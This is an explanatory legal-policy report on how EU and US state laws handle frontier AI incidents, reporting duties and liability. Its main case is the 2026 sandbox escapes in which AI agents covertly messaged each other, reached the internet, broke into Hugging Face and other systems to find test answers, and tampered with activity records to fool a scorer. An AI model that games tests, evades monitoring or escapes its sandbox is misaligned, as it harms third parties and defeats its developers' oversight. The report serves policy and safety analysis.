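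The European approach is less predictable, because developers cannot be sure beforehand what the AI Office will accept. It also depends heavily on the regulator's competence. Developers send their model reports to the AI Office, and the public gets a summary only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex relied on OpenAI's published framework. If the AI Office missed something, a European watchdog would have less public information to use.

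### Whether a voluntary code has any force

Companies don't have to sign the Code, but those that don't must still obey Article 55. Under the consolidated text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a developer that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a developer compare its measures with those in the Code, so regulators may still use the Code to assess a developer that rejects it. The Commission also warns that the developer may receive more requests for information and for access to its models.

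Most of the leading developers signed. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the signatories, and Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral AI joined them in 2025. That summer, Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign at all.

The complaint that signatories choose their own criteria is harder to answer. A lax company could set its highest risk tier so high that none of its models would reach it for years. It would have to justify that choice to the AI Office, but the Code, like SB 53, does not prescribe where the tiers should lie. However, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, so the AI Office could find that a developer followed its own criteria but still broke the law because they were too weak. California's Attorney General has no such power under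 SB 53. The AI Office has not yet used this power publicly, and a developer that had followed an officially approved process would probably contest such a finding in court.

### The AI Office's powers and the size of fines

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had four main powers over developers of general-purpose models.

| Power | What it allows | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Demanding documents and answers from a developer | 91 |
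| Evaluation | Testing a model, directly or through independent experts, with access that can include source code | 92 |
| Corrective measures | Requesting safeguards, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | 93 |
| Fines | Penalising breaches of the Act, misleading answers and refusal of access | 101 |

The office can evaluate a model if a developer's documents are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the office can request safeguards. The developer may then offer its own commitments, which the Commission can make binding. This partly resembles SB 53, except that the regulator must first find the commitments adequate.

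*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, while the maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €200 million could be fined up to 7.5 per cent of its turnover.

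The Commission can fine a developer only for an intentional or negligent breach, so a company that took every precaution a careful developer would have taken should not be fined because its model did something nobody could have prevented. The European rule is therefore closer to the reasonable care standard in SB 1047 than to strict liability. But corrective measures do not depend on fault, so the AI Office could ask even a blameless developer to withdraw a model that proved dangerous.

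### Models that escape during testing

The agents that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 raised a problem that the Act's drafters may not have expected, which is that an agent that escapes from a test may be running on a model the Act excludes. The Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy and AI governance professionals. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described the Act to Soares as "product legislation" and said that experts had not settled how far the AI Office can act against a model before its release.

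The Commission holds that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. Article 55's mention of risks from development supports this reading, as does the notification rule, which can apply before training ends. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model can count as placed on the market when a developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk.

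The Commission's argument is strongest for a model that the company later releases in Europe, because the model's development is then part of the history of a regulated product. The argument is weaker for a prototype that never leaves the laboratory, because the developer may never have placed anything on the EU market. If the exclusion does apply to such a prototype, a developer that withheld a model because it was too dangerous would have fewer duties for it than for the safer model it sold.

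The Act does not extend the exclusion to testing in real-world conditions, but it defines this as testing outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data. A company whose agent broke out of a simulation would argue that it had not planned any such test. This differs from an autonomy defence because the developer would be arguing that the law did not yet apply to its model, whether or not the agent had acted on its own.

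### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in Europe, describes supervision before August as very cooperative. He concludes that the office now expects companies to have their documents ready, and to have signed the Code or complied with it in another way. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) explains that such requests are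 only a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation.

The Commission sharpened its language in September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that it was high time for developers to "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public over specific incidents. On 9 October, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

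Five days later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent requests for information. The Commission asks developers of the most advanced models about external evaluation, how they monitor people's use of the models, and security, including whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of. By early December, the Commission had not announced a fine or a recall.

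Staffing may limit what the AI Office can do with the answers. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when the office's powers began, Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Commission has added a lead scientific adviser for testing and a whistleblower channel, and it can draw on the Scientific Panel's 60 experts. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the office has the legal powers it needs but not enough political backing, resources or technical expertise. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, called the requests a necessary first step that would not be enough to enforce the Act.

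Even a recall might achieve little, because a developer can shut down one model and carry on with another. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin, who made this point to Soares, wants regulators to specify what they could require to prevent further incidents. He suggests, for example, restricting models' internet access until the developer has fixed the safety problem. When a model escapes from a test, there may be no product to withdraw, so this restriction would be more useful than a recall. But the AI Office would first have to establish that the Act covers the test.

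## The duty to report incidents and the Hugging Face breach

SB 53, the RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the EU AI Act all require developers to report certain incidents, so that regulators can learn of events such as a model's escape and respond. Yet after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, California officials concluded that the state's law had not required a report.

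### What developers must report, to whom and how fast

The critical safety incidents that frontier developers must report under SB 53 fall into four categories, as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) sets out:

1. Theft of a model's weights (its numerical parameters), or unauthorised access or changes to them, that results in death or bodily injury.
2. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
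3. Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and only if it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The report can be very brief. It must give the date, why the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The public cannot obtain the report under the state's records law, though the Office of Emergency Services may pass it to the legislature, the governor or federal authorities. From 2027 the office must also send the legislature and governor a yearly summary that does not identify any company. Members of the public can report incidents too, but the office is required to review only developers'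 reports.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident exactly as California's SB 53 does. Any gap in California's definition therefore exists in all three states.

The EU Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". It defines these as incidents that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The Code of Practice adds deadlines, which start when a developer learns that its model was involved.

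| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Listed events that demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm | 72 hours | Attorney General |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority, such as the police, for the 24-hour notice |
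| RAISE Act, amended (from 2027) | Same as SB 53 | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incident | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | AI Office |

### How late amendments narrowed California's list

SB 53's reporting requirement was originally much broader. Under the bill as it stood in July 2025, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a developer would have had to report any theft of model weights, even if nobody was hurt. It would also have had to report any loss of control that caused "damage to rights in money or property", and any case of a model deceiving its developer, even without evidence of catastrophic risk.

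The September amendments limited the incident categories for theft of model weights and loss of control to cases of death or injury, and added the catastrophic-risk test to the deception category. In its later analysis, the committee listed the first change among the concessions to the bill's opponents. It also warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions, because the amendments had been printed late the previous week. At the hearing on 11 September, each side had two witnesses with two minutes each, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

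In a hypothetical case, an agent poses as a bank employee and steals $400 million. The July text would probably have required the developer to report this as a loss of control that damaged property. The law as passed would not, because nobody was injured, the loss is below a billion dollars, and the agent deceived the bank rather than its own developer.

### The July 2026 breach

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents running on these models found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet, although the company had not enabled either in many of the training environments. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage, and OpenAI's security team rebuilt the affected system. But the leaders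 of that response did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance, and the company resumed its tests. By 8 July the agents were communicating again.

OpenAI was testing the models on ExploitGym, a set of difficult hacking tasks, some of which may have no solution. It had turned off safeguards that it applies to its public products so that it could measure the models' maximum capability. Agents that could not solve their tasks looked for the answers elsewhere. They targeted Hugging Face as a possible source and had gained access to its systems by 11 July.

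Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent system". The company had found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the models and datasets it hosts for the public. OpenAI had not yet connected the attack to its own tests. An internal alert on 19 July led its investigators to the agents, and they made the connection the next day. In its public admission on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face had already stopped the activity on its systems by the time the two companies' teams spoke.

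The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research later examined about 1,300 records of the agents' work. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of them ran on an unreleased research model. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity. The agents also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on other online services.

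In its August account, OpenAI calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" and says they were trying to cheat and rarely gave up. It also concedes that it already had software to monitor models' written reasoning but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, and writes that the incident "should never have occurred". Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying in July, "We had a significant security incident", though the article's headline attributes the hack to the model.

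The day before OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face breach, it announced that another unreleased model had escaped a test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own test records and found three cases in which its models had entered real organisations' systems. Meta also disclosed a breakout. Mission Local notes that another case, in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German website in May, became public through Reuters' reporting. Break-ins at government and other databases followed in September, prompting Higgins's objection to the word "rogue".

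### Whether SB 53 required a report

Three of the law's categories clearly do not cover the Hugging Face breach. The categories for weight theft and loss of control require a death or injury, and although OpenAI lost control of its agents, nobody was killed or injured. The third category requires harm from a catastrophic risk, and the damage came nowhere near that scale. The law therefore requires a report only if the breach fits the deception category, and Arnold and Llerena doubt that it meets all of that category's conditions.

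Arnold and Llerena first consider whether the agents deceived OpenAI. The agents had slipped past restrictions and used stolen information to complete their developer's test, which looks deceptive but could also be described as using every available means to solve a task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, there was no public information about whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. More evidence became available in August. Greenblatt reports that agents tampered with records of their activity, mainly so that an automated scorer would accept their cheating, though they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans".

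SB 53 refers to deceptive techniques against the developer and does not require that a human be deceived. The scorer and the records both belonged to OpenAI. A company could still argue that a scorer grades answers and is not part of its "controls or monitoring". That argument is less convincing for records of an agent's actions, because investigators depend on them.

The law's exception for evaluations covers only those designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning the deception. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking on set tasks in a closed environment, and Arnold and Llerena conclude that the incident arguably falls outside the exception. KQED reported that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the text better. If the exception covered every test, a developer would never have to report what its models did before release.

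Arnold and Llerena consider the last condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to satisfy. The breach caused limited financial loss, far short of 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. They write that autonomous hacking makes a model more dangerous, but that most improvements in models' capabilities do too.

There is also a reasonable case that the incident demonstrated a material increase in risk. SB 53 lists unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of the developer's control as routes to catastrophe, and these agents did both. The condition concerns risk, so the small loss does not settle the question. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can take dangerous actions that no human directed. It would be awkward for the company to publish that and also maintain that the incident demonstrated no material increase in risk. But the statute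 does not give a baseline for measuring the increase, and a court might decide that the breach had revealed a danger that already existed.

The state took the narrower view. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, any report was due by 4 August. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, testified to two legislative committees that the breach had not met SB 53's threshold and that what the state knew came from voluntary public disclosure (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). The office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

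Snow did not say which threshold the breach had failed to meet. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, raised several possibilities, apparently including the amount of computation used in training. The law's computing threshold would matter because the duty to report covers only models above it. Developers are encouraged but not required to report incidents involving smaller models, and Anthropic's witness said that one of the models in the company's own cases was not a frontier model. OpenAI's witness, John Lindsay, declined to classify the breach in legal terms until OpenAI had finished its investigation.

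The state's conclusion was defensible on the facts known in early August. It became harder to defend at the end of the month, when METR and Redwood Research published their evidence of tampering. That evidence could also have started a new 15-day period if OpenAI learned from it that the incident qualified.

### What SB 1047 and the European rule would have required

SB 1047 would have required a developer to report each AI safety incident affecting a model the bill covered, including autonomous behaviour that no user had requested. No one had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI might have argued that it had requested hacking, but it had requested it only inside a test. The bill also listed the critical failure of a developer's technical controls, which describes the escape well. An incident did not have to involve deception or injury to be reportable under the bill.

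Under SB 1047, the state would still have had to show that the incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. This requirement was similar to the last condition in SB 53 but somewhat easier to meet, because critical harm began at $500 million and the increase did not have to be "material". Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the breach. He is probably right if OpenAI's models exceeded the bill's computing and cost thresholds.

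SB 1047 might have produced a report before the attack. Its 72-hour reporting period began when a developer learned of an incident or of facts that gave it reason to believe one had occurred. OpenAI's internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission in late May, about six weeks before other agents broke into Hugging Face. Lawyers could have disputed whether this access demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. But a cautious company would have had reason to report it anyway, and the Attorney General would have had reason to ask what the company was doing about it.

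The breach fits the European Code's definition more easily than any of the American ones. The Code's five-day deadline applies to serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, that a model directly or indirectly caused. OpenAI has signed the Code, so it would have had until 25 July to submit its first report. The Code also requires far more than SB 53's short statement. The first report must cover the harm, the chain of events and the model's part in them. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

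But the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cyberattacks. A developer could argue that a voluntary code cannot broaden that definition, and that the theft of some internal data was not serious harm to property. The Act also may not cover a research model that never reaches the market. GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack weakens this argument, because Sol agents copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. A report limited to Sol would have told the AI Office that an attack had happened but left out most of it.

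### A developer's duty that depends on a machine's deception

Legislators sensibly included a deception category in SB 53 to learn early about models that undermine their developers' tests and monitoring. Developers rely on these checks to judge whether a model is safe, so a model that undermines them is dangerous even if it has not yet hurt anyone. But the September amendments left this as the only category that does not require death, injury or catastrophic damage, so it now has to cover every other kind of warning as well.

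It does this badly because it takes account of the model's deception but not the developer's carelessness. Anthropic's three cases show this. Kyla Guru, a policy manager at the company, told the August hearing that an outside contractor had mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access. They found that they did, and got into the systems of three organisations with names similar to the fictional targets in the test. The models had no barrier to get around, so they had no need to deceive anyone. A developer may therefore have to report an agent that uses deception to escape a strong sandbox, but not one that gets out because the sandbox was left connected to the internet.

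Critics who object to talk of misalignment have a strong point here, because whether the company owes the state a report depends on how someone describes the model's behaviour. The company has most of the evidence and is the first to describe that behaviour. In its July statement, OpenAI called its models "hyperfocused on finding a solution". Under that description, the models were overzealous and the deception category would not apply. It might apply if the agents were falsifying records to defeat monitoring. Nothing suggests that OpenAI chose the word to avoid a report, but the law gives companies a reason to prefer that kind of language.

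Arnold and Llerena make a related objection about timing. Often nobody can tell whether a model was deceptive, or whether an incident points to a greater danger, until someone has investigated. Incident reports are supposed to provide information for that investigation, but under SB 53 the developer doesn't have to report anything until it has answered these questions.

Voluntary disclosure partly filled the gap. Arnold and Llerena had listed questions that the public needed answered, such as how OpenAI detected the breach and whether it had seen earlier warning signs, and OpenAI's August report answered both. Bauer-Kahan told the hearing that the companies' disclosures were probably more useful than anything SB 53 would have produced. But OpenAI also set the limits of what it disclosed. It agreed with METR and Redwood Research that they would study the agents' behaviour but not the effectiveness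 of OpenAI's safeguards or the quality of its own investigation, which bear most directly on its responsibility.

### Proposals to change the rule

Arnold and Llerena would keep deception and loss of control as grounds for a report but require neither. Developers would also report events that were unexpected, revealed advanced abilities in areas such as hacking or biology, or exposed safety and security failures. They would have to report theft of a model or loss of control even if it did no harm. An agency would have the power to adjust the list and to investigate. To limit the burden, developers could send a simple notice during an emergency and a fuller report afterwards, and report less urgent events periodically.

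A broader rule would bring in more trivial reports, and the Office of Emergency Services might struggle to pick out the serious ones. That problem seems tolerable while the reports are a few sentences long. It would be more serious for the detailed reports that Arnold and Llerena also want, and they accept that narrower triggers make sense for those.

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law that would force AI companies to disclose attacks by their agents. In a LinkedIn post on 21 August, OpenAI asked for changes to SB 53. It was the first major AI developer to do so, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI wants developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen security throughout development. It would define a serious incident as conduct that could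 "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

That definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face, and probably Anthropic's three cases, without any inquiry into deception. But it would leave out a good deal, including warnings like those OpenAI had missed before causing that harm. A model that escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub would not necessarily have bypassed anyone else's security. The agents that OpenAI's staff noticed in late May had so far only got around OpenAI's own controls.

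Some observers suspected that the request served OpenAI's interests. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, said the added costs could become a "moat" protecting established developers from smaller ones. OpenAI had made much the same argument against state regulation a year earlier, writing to Newsom that "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot". A Business Insider journalist also took a cynical view, suggesting that OpenAI could advertise how powerful its unreleased models were and then take credit for restraining them.

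The moat argument is fairly weak against a reporting rule, because SB 53 applies only to companies that train models on an enormous scale, and they can afford to write a report. The argument is more plausible for constant monitoring during training, which costs more. Kimura also thought the protections might be necessary whatever OpenAI's motives. Nathan Calvin of Encode had found OpenAI's account of its past support for SB 53 "a little funny", but he welcomed the request because many policymakers had not grasped that a model can be dangerous before its release.

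Wiener's spokesperson did not respond when Politico asked about OpenAI's proposal. In July, Wiener had told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong but did not regard the work as finished. By September he was emphasising what the state had lost with SB 1047. In his office's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, he and the legislators behind the New York and Illinois laws also called for an independently verified agreement among AI companies to slow development until safety research catches up. Such an agreement would address the speed of development rather than the reporting rule.

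OpenAI had made its request in the last days of California's legislative session. The main frontier AI bill to pass in those days was SB 813, the voluntary auditing scheme. The Assembly approved it by 67 votes to 6 on 30 August, and it has since become law. The state has until January 2028 to start certifying auditors. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) points to a practical difficulty with such audits. An investigator that depends on a company for access to its models is in a weak position to ask about the company's failures, and METR's investigation of the breach used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free.

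SB 813 adds a chapter elsewhere in California's statutes and does not change SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, its ban on new state incident-reporting obligations could prevent California from widening that definition later. The effect would depend largely on whether the federal bill's own reporting duty covered an attack in which nobody was hurt and the model deceived no one.

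## Who is liable for harm, and whether a developer can blame the model's autonomy

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would help Hugging Face recover its losses from the July break-in. Both laws set rules for developers and let the state penalise violations. Whether a developer must also compensate the people its model harms depends on older law, mainly negligence and product liability. In California it also depends on AB 316, a 2025 statute that stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy for the harm.

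### Breaking a safety law and owing compensation

SB 53's penalty clause, California's *Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025), penalizes developers for missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and failures to follow their own frameworks. It does not penalize harm itself, so a developer that obeyed every rule would owe nothing under the clause even after a disaster. While the bill awaited Newsom's signature, Senator Scott Wiener's office said in a press release, *What They Are Saying*, that the bill "does not impose any new liability for harms caused by AI systems". Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that liability provisions were traded away after lobbying by the technology industry. The only private parties who can sue under SB 53 are employees whose company silenced or punished them for reporting a danger.

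The New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act expressly creates no "private right of action", meaning a right for private parties to sue over a violation. The first version had the same rule, so Governor Hochul's amendment did not take this right away from victims. Like SB 53, the Act leaves existing remedies under other laws intact.

A violation can still help a victim indirectly. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that courts often treat the breach of a protective statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence. This applies only if the legislature meant the statute to protect people from the kind of harm that occurred. If a developer skipped a cyberattack test it had promised in its framework, and its agent then attacked a hospital, the hospital would argue that the violation shows negligence. The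 developer would reply that SB 53 was meant to address catastrophic risk, not a loss of a few million dollars. That reply is fairly strong for ordinary losses.

But the broken promise would be useful evidence even if a court gave the statute no weight. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already have legal force through negligence law. A court could therefore use a framework that a company wrote to satisfy SB 53 as a standard for judging conduct in a suit unrelated to that law.

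### What a victim has to prove

To win a negligence case, a victim has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the kind of loss the law compensates. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a developer owes this duty to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk, whether or not they have a contract with it. However, American courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial losses, where nobody was injured and no property was damaged. A company whose staff spent a month investigating a break-in might therefore struggle to recover the wages it paid them.

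AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* explains that courts judge breach of duty by considering the foreseeable risks, the gravity of the possible harm and the burden of adequate safeguards. In a 1947 case, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a precaution is due if its burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). For example, if monitoring a test would cost $100,000 and prevent a 2 per cent chance of a $20 million loss, leaving it out would be negligent because the expected loss is $400,000. Juries rarely have such exact figures, but the same reasoning could count against OpenAI, because it already owned monitoring software and did not run it on the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach.

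Causation can be harder to prove. The victim must show that the developer's carelessness caused the loss, and several companies may stand between the developer and the victim. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never find out that AI was involved, let alone which model.

The harm must also have been foreseeable, a concept the same article calls "somewhat nebulous and pliable". Courts sometimes label an injury unforeseeable because they think it would be unfair to make the defendant pay. In one of the article's hypothetical cases, a user tells a model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended or predicted. The authors think the developer may still be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions against this kind of malfunction. They wrote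 this in May 2024, two years before OpenAI's agents stole credentials to look for test answers.

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defends negligence as the main basis for developers' liability but wants courts to change it by compensating economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. Ramakrishnan also wants courts to adopt a malfunction doctrine, under which such behaviour would be enough to get the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. This matters because most evidence of carelessness is on the developer's computers. Under that doctrine, describing a model as a thief would help the victim's case against the company, whereas critics of the word "rogue" fear that such language would hurt it.

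The article also warns that fear of liability may discourage developers from doing research that society needs. A developer that investigates a new danger and publishes its findings creates evidence that the danger was foreseeable. Ramakrishnan concludes that regulation before harm occurs is urgently needed. Lawsuits can also take years, most end in settlements that create no precedent, and no company can pay more in damages than it owns.

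Strict liability already applies to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI development could conceivably qualify, since few firms do it and the risks may be unusually large. But courts seldom add activities to this category, and they usually don't apply the rule to a dangerous object once the manufacturer has sold it.

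### Is a model a product?

Product liability makes commercial sellers liable for injuries from foreseeable uses of defective products, including products with a defective design or inadequate warnings, according to LawAI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2024). In theory, how careful the seller was doesn't matter, though van der Merwe and colleagues point out that many of the tests resemble negligence. The difference from negligence can still matter in California, where once a victim proves that a product's design caused an injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

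As of 2024, American courts had most often held, in the few relevant cases, that software is not a product unless it is part of a physical one, so a chatbot probably did not count, though a self-driving car did. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* describes an "implicit liability wall" around software, partly because tort law mostly concerns physical harm and partly because nobody has settled what careful software development looks like. It warns that lawsuits could halt the growth that software has driven for two decades. This economic argument would apply equally to an innovative drug company, which still has to pay for defective drugs.

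The legal barrier to treating AI systems as products has already weakened. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed a mother to sue the chatbot company Character Technologies over her son's suicide. The court treated the app as a product to the extent that her claims concerned its design and not the ideas its chatbot expressed. That September, US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products under federal law. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute (2026) published a model state bill that would designate frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, with an exception involving third parties. The bill's stated purpose is to tie liability to the ability to test and safeguard the underlying model.

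Even if every state adopted that bill, product liability would be a poor fit for some of the 2026 incidents. Ramakrishnan says product liability may not cover some activities, including internal use of models and storage of their weights. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never sold. Negligence does not require a sale, so it is the better basis for a claim when a model escapes during testing.

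### What AB 316 forbids and permits

A separate California law, AB 316, addresses autonomy. It created *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which applies when a plaintiff alleges that AI harmed them and sues someone who "developed, modified, or used" it. The defendant may not raise the defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

The section has no computing threshold, revenue test or minimum loss, so it covers OpenAI, a start-up that fine-tunes OpenAI's model, and a dentist who uses the fine-tuned model to book appointments. Its definition of AI, like SB 53's, includes systems that pursue aims nobody gave them. The section is written for suits over harm to the plaintiff, so it fits a victim's suit better than a state's suit for a civil penalty.

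AB 316 leaves every other affirmative defence in place. An affirmative defence can defeat a claim even if the plaintiff's account is true, for example because the plaintiff sued too late. Defendants may also present evidence about causation, foreseeability and whether someone else was partly at fault. The plaintiff must still prove every element of the claim.

Legislators added this list of permitted defences late, after the industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that courts might exclude all evidence about an AI system, even where it was relevant to causation, foreseeability or other people's fault. In response, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) states that the bill already allowed such evidence. The Senate still amended the bill on 2 September to make this clear, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316*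 (2025). LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records that the Assembly then approved it by 78 votes to none. Newsom signed it on 13 October, two weeks after SB 53, and both laws took effect on 1 January 2026.

Assemblymember Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, had more familiar harms in mind than escaping agents. In a statement from her office, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), she cited cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide. The Organization for Social Media Safety, a sponsor of the bill, feared decades of litigation in which companies would argue that autonomous AI was responsible instead of them.

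There is little evidence that defendants were winning by blaming an AI's autonomy. The Senate committee knew of no successful use of this defence, and its only example of an attempt was Air Canada's. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. The tribunal member wrote that Air Canada was in effect arguing that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity", and called the argument remarkable. The committee's analysis quotes a news report that attributes the phrase to the airline itself. Air Canada had to pay $812.02. It was only a user of the technology, but the law firm Baker Botts writes that some AI developers have attempted the defence too.

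Developers have had better arguments than blaming the model's autonomy. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. In its answer that November, OpenAI argued that Adam's own misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm, a kind of argument that AB 316 allows. It did not blame the chatbot's autonomy.

AB 316 probably changed the outcome of few cases in 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee expected it to encourage some lawsuits, each costing about $10,500 in staff time per day in court, but did not estimate how many. The law matters more for later cases, in which agents act with little direction and the defense that the AI acted autonomously would sound more plausible than it did for a chatbot on an airline's website.

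AB 316 also addresses autonomy more directly than any of the frontier statutes. SB 53 defines a model's evasion of control as a danger and makes large developers plan for it, but does not specify what a developer may argue in court after someone has been hurt. The RAISE Act's clause about another "person, entity, or factor" leaves room for a developer to blame the model. AB 316 permits evidence about the fault of other people and entities, but does not include "factor" or any other term that might describe a model. AB 316 settles the question in California, while New York judges would have to decide it under older law.

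### How the forbidden argument can return

Suppose a chain of clinics uses an agent to find cheaper vaccines. The agent breaks into a supplier's computers to read its confidential price list and accidentally disables the refrigeration controls. Vaccines worth $3 million spoil. The supplier sues the model's developer for negligence in California.

If an AI purchasing agent hacks a supplier, AB 316 bars the developer from arguing that the model decided to break in by itself and that no employee told it to. The developer can still dispute foreseeability by arguing that no careful company could have expected the hack, because the behaviour emerged during training and never appeared in a test. The same engineers might give much the same evidence for either argument.

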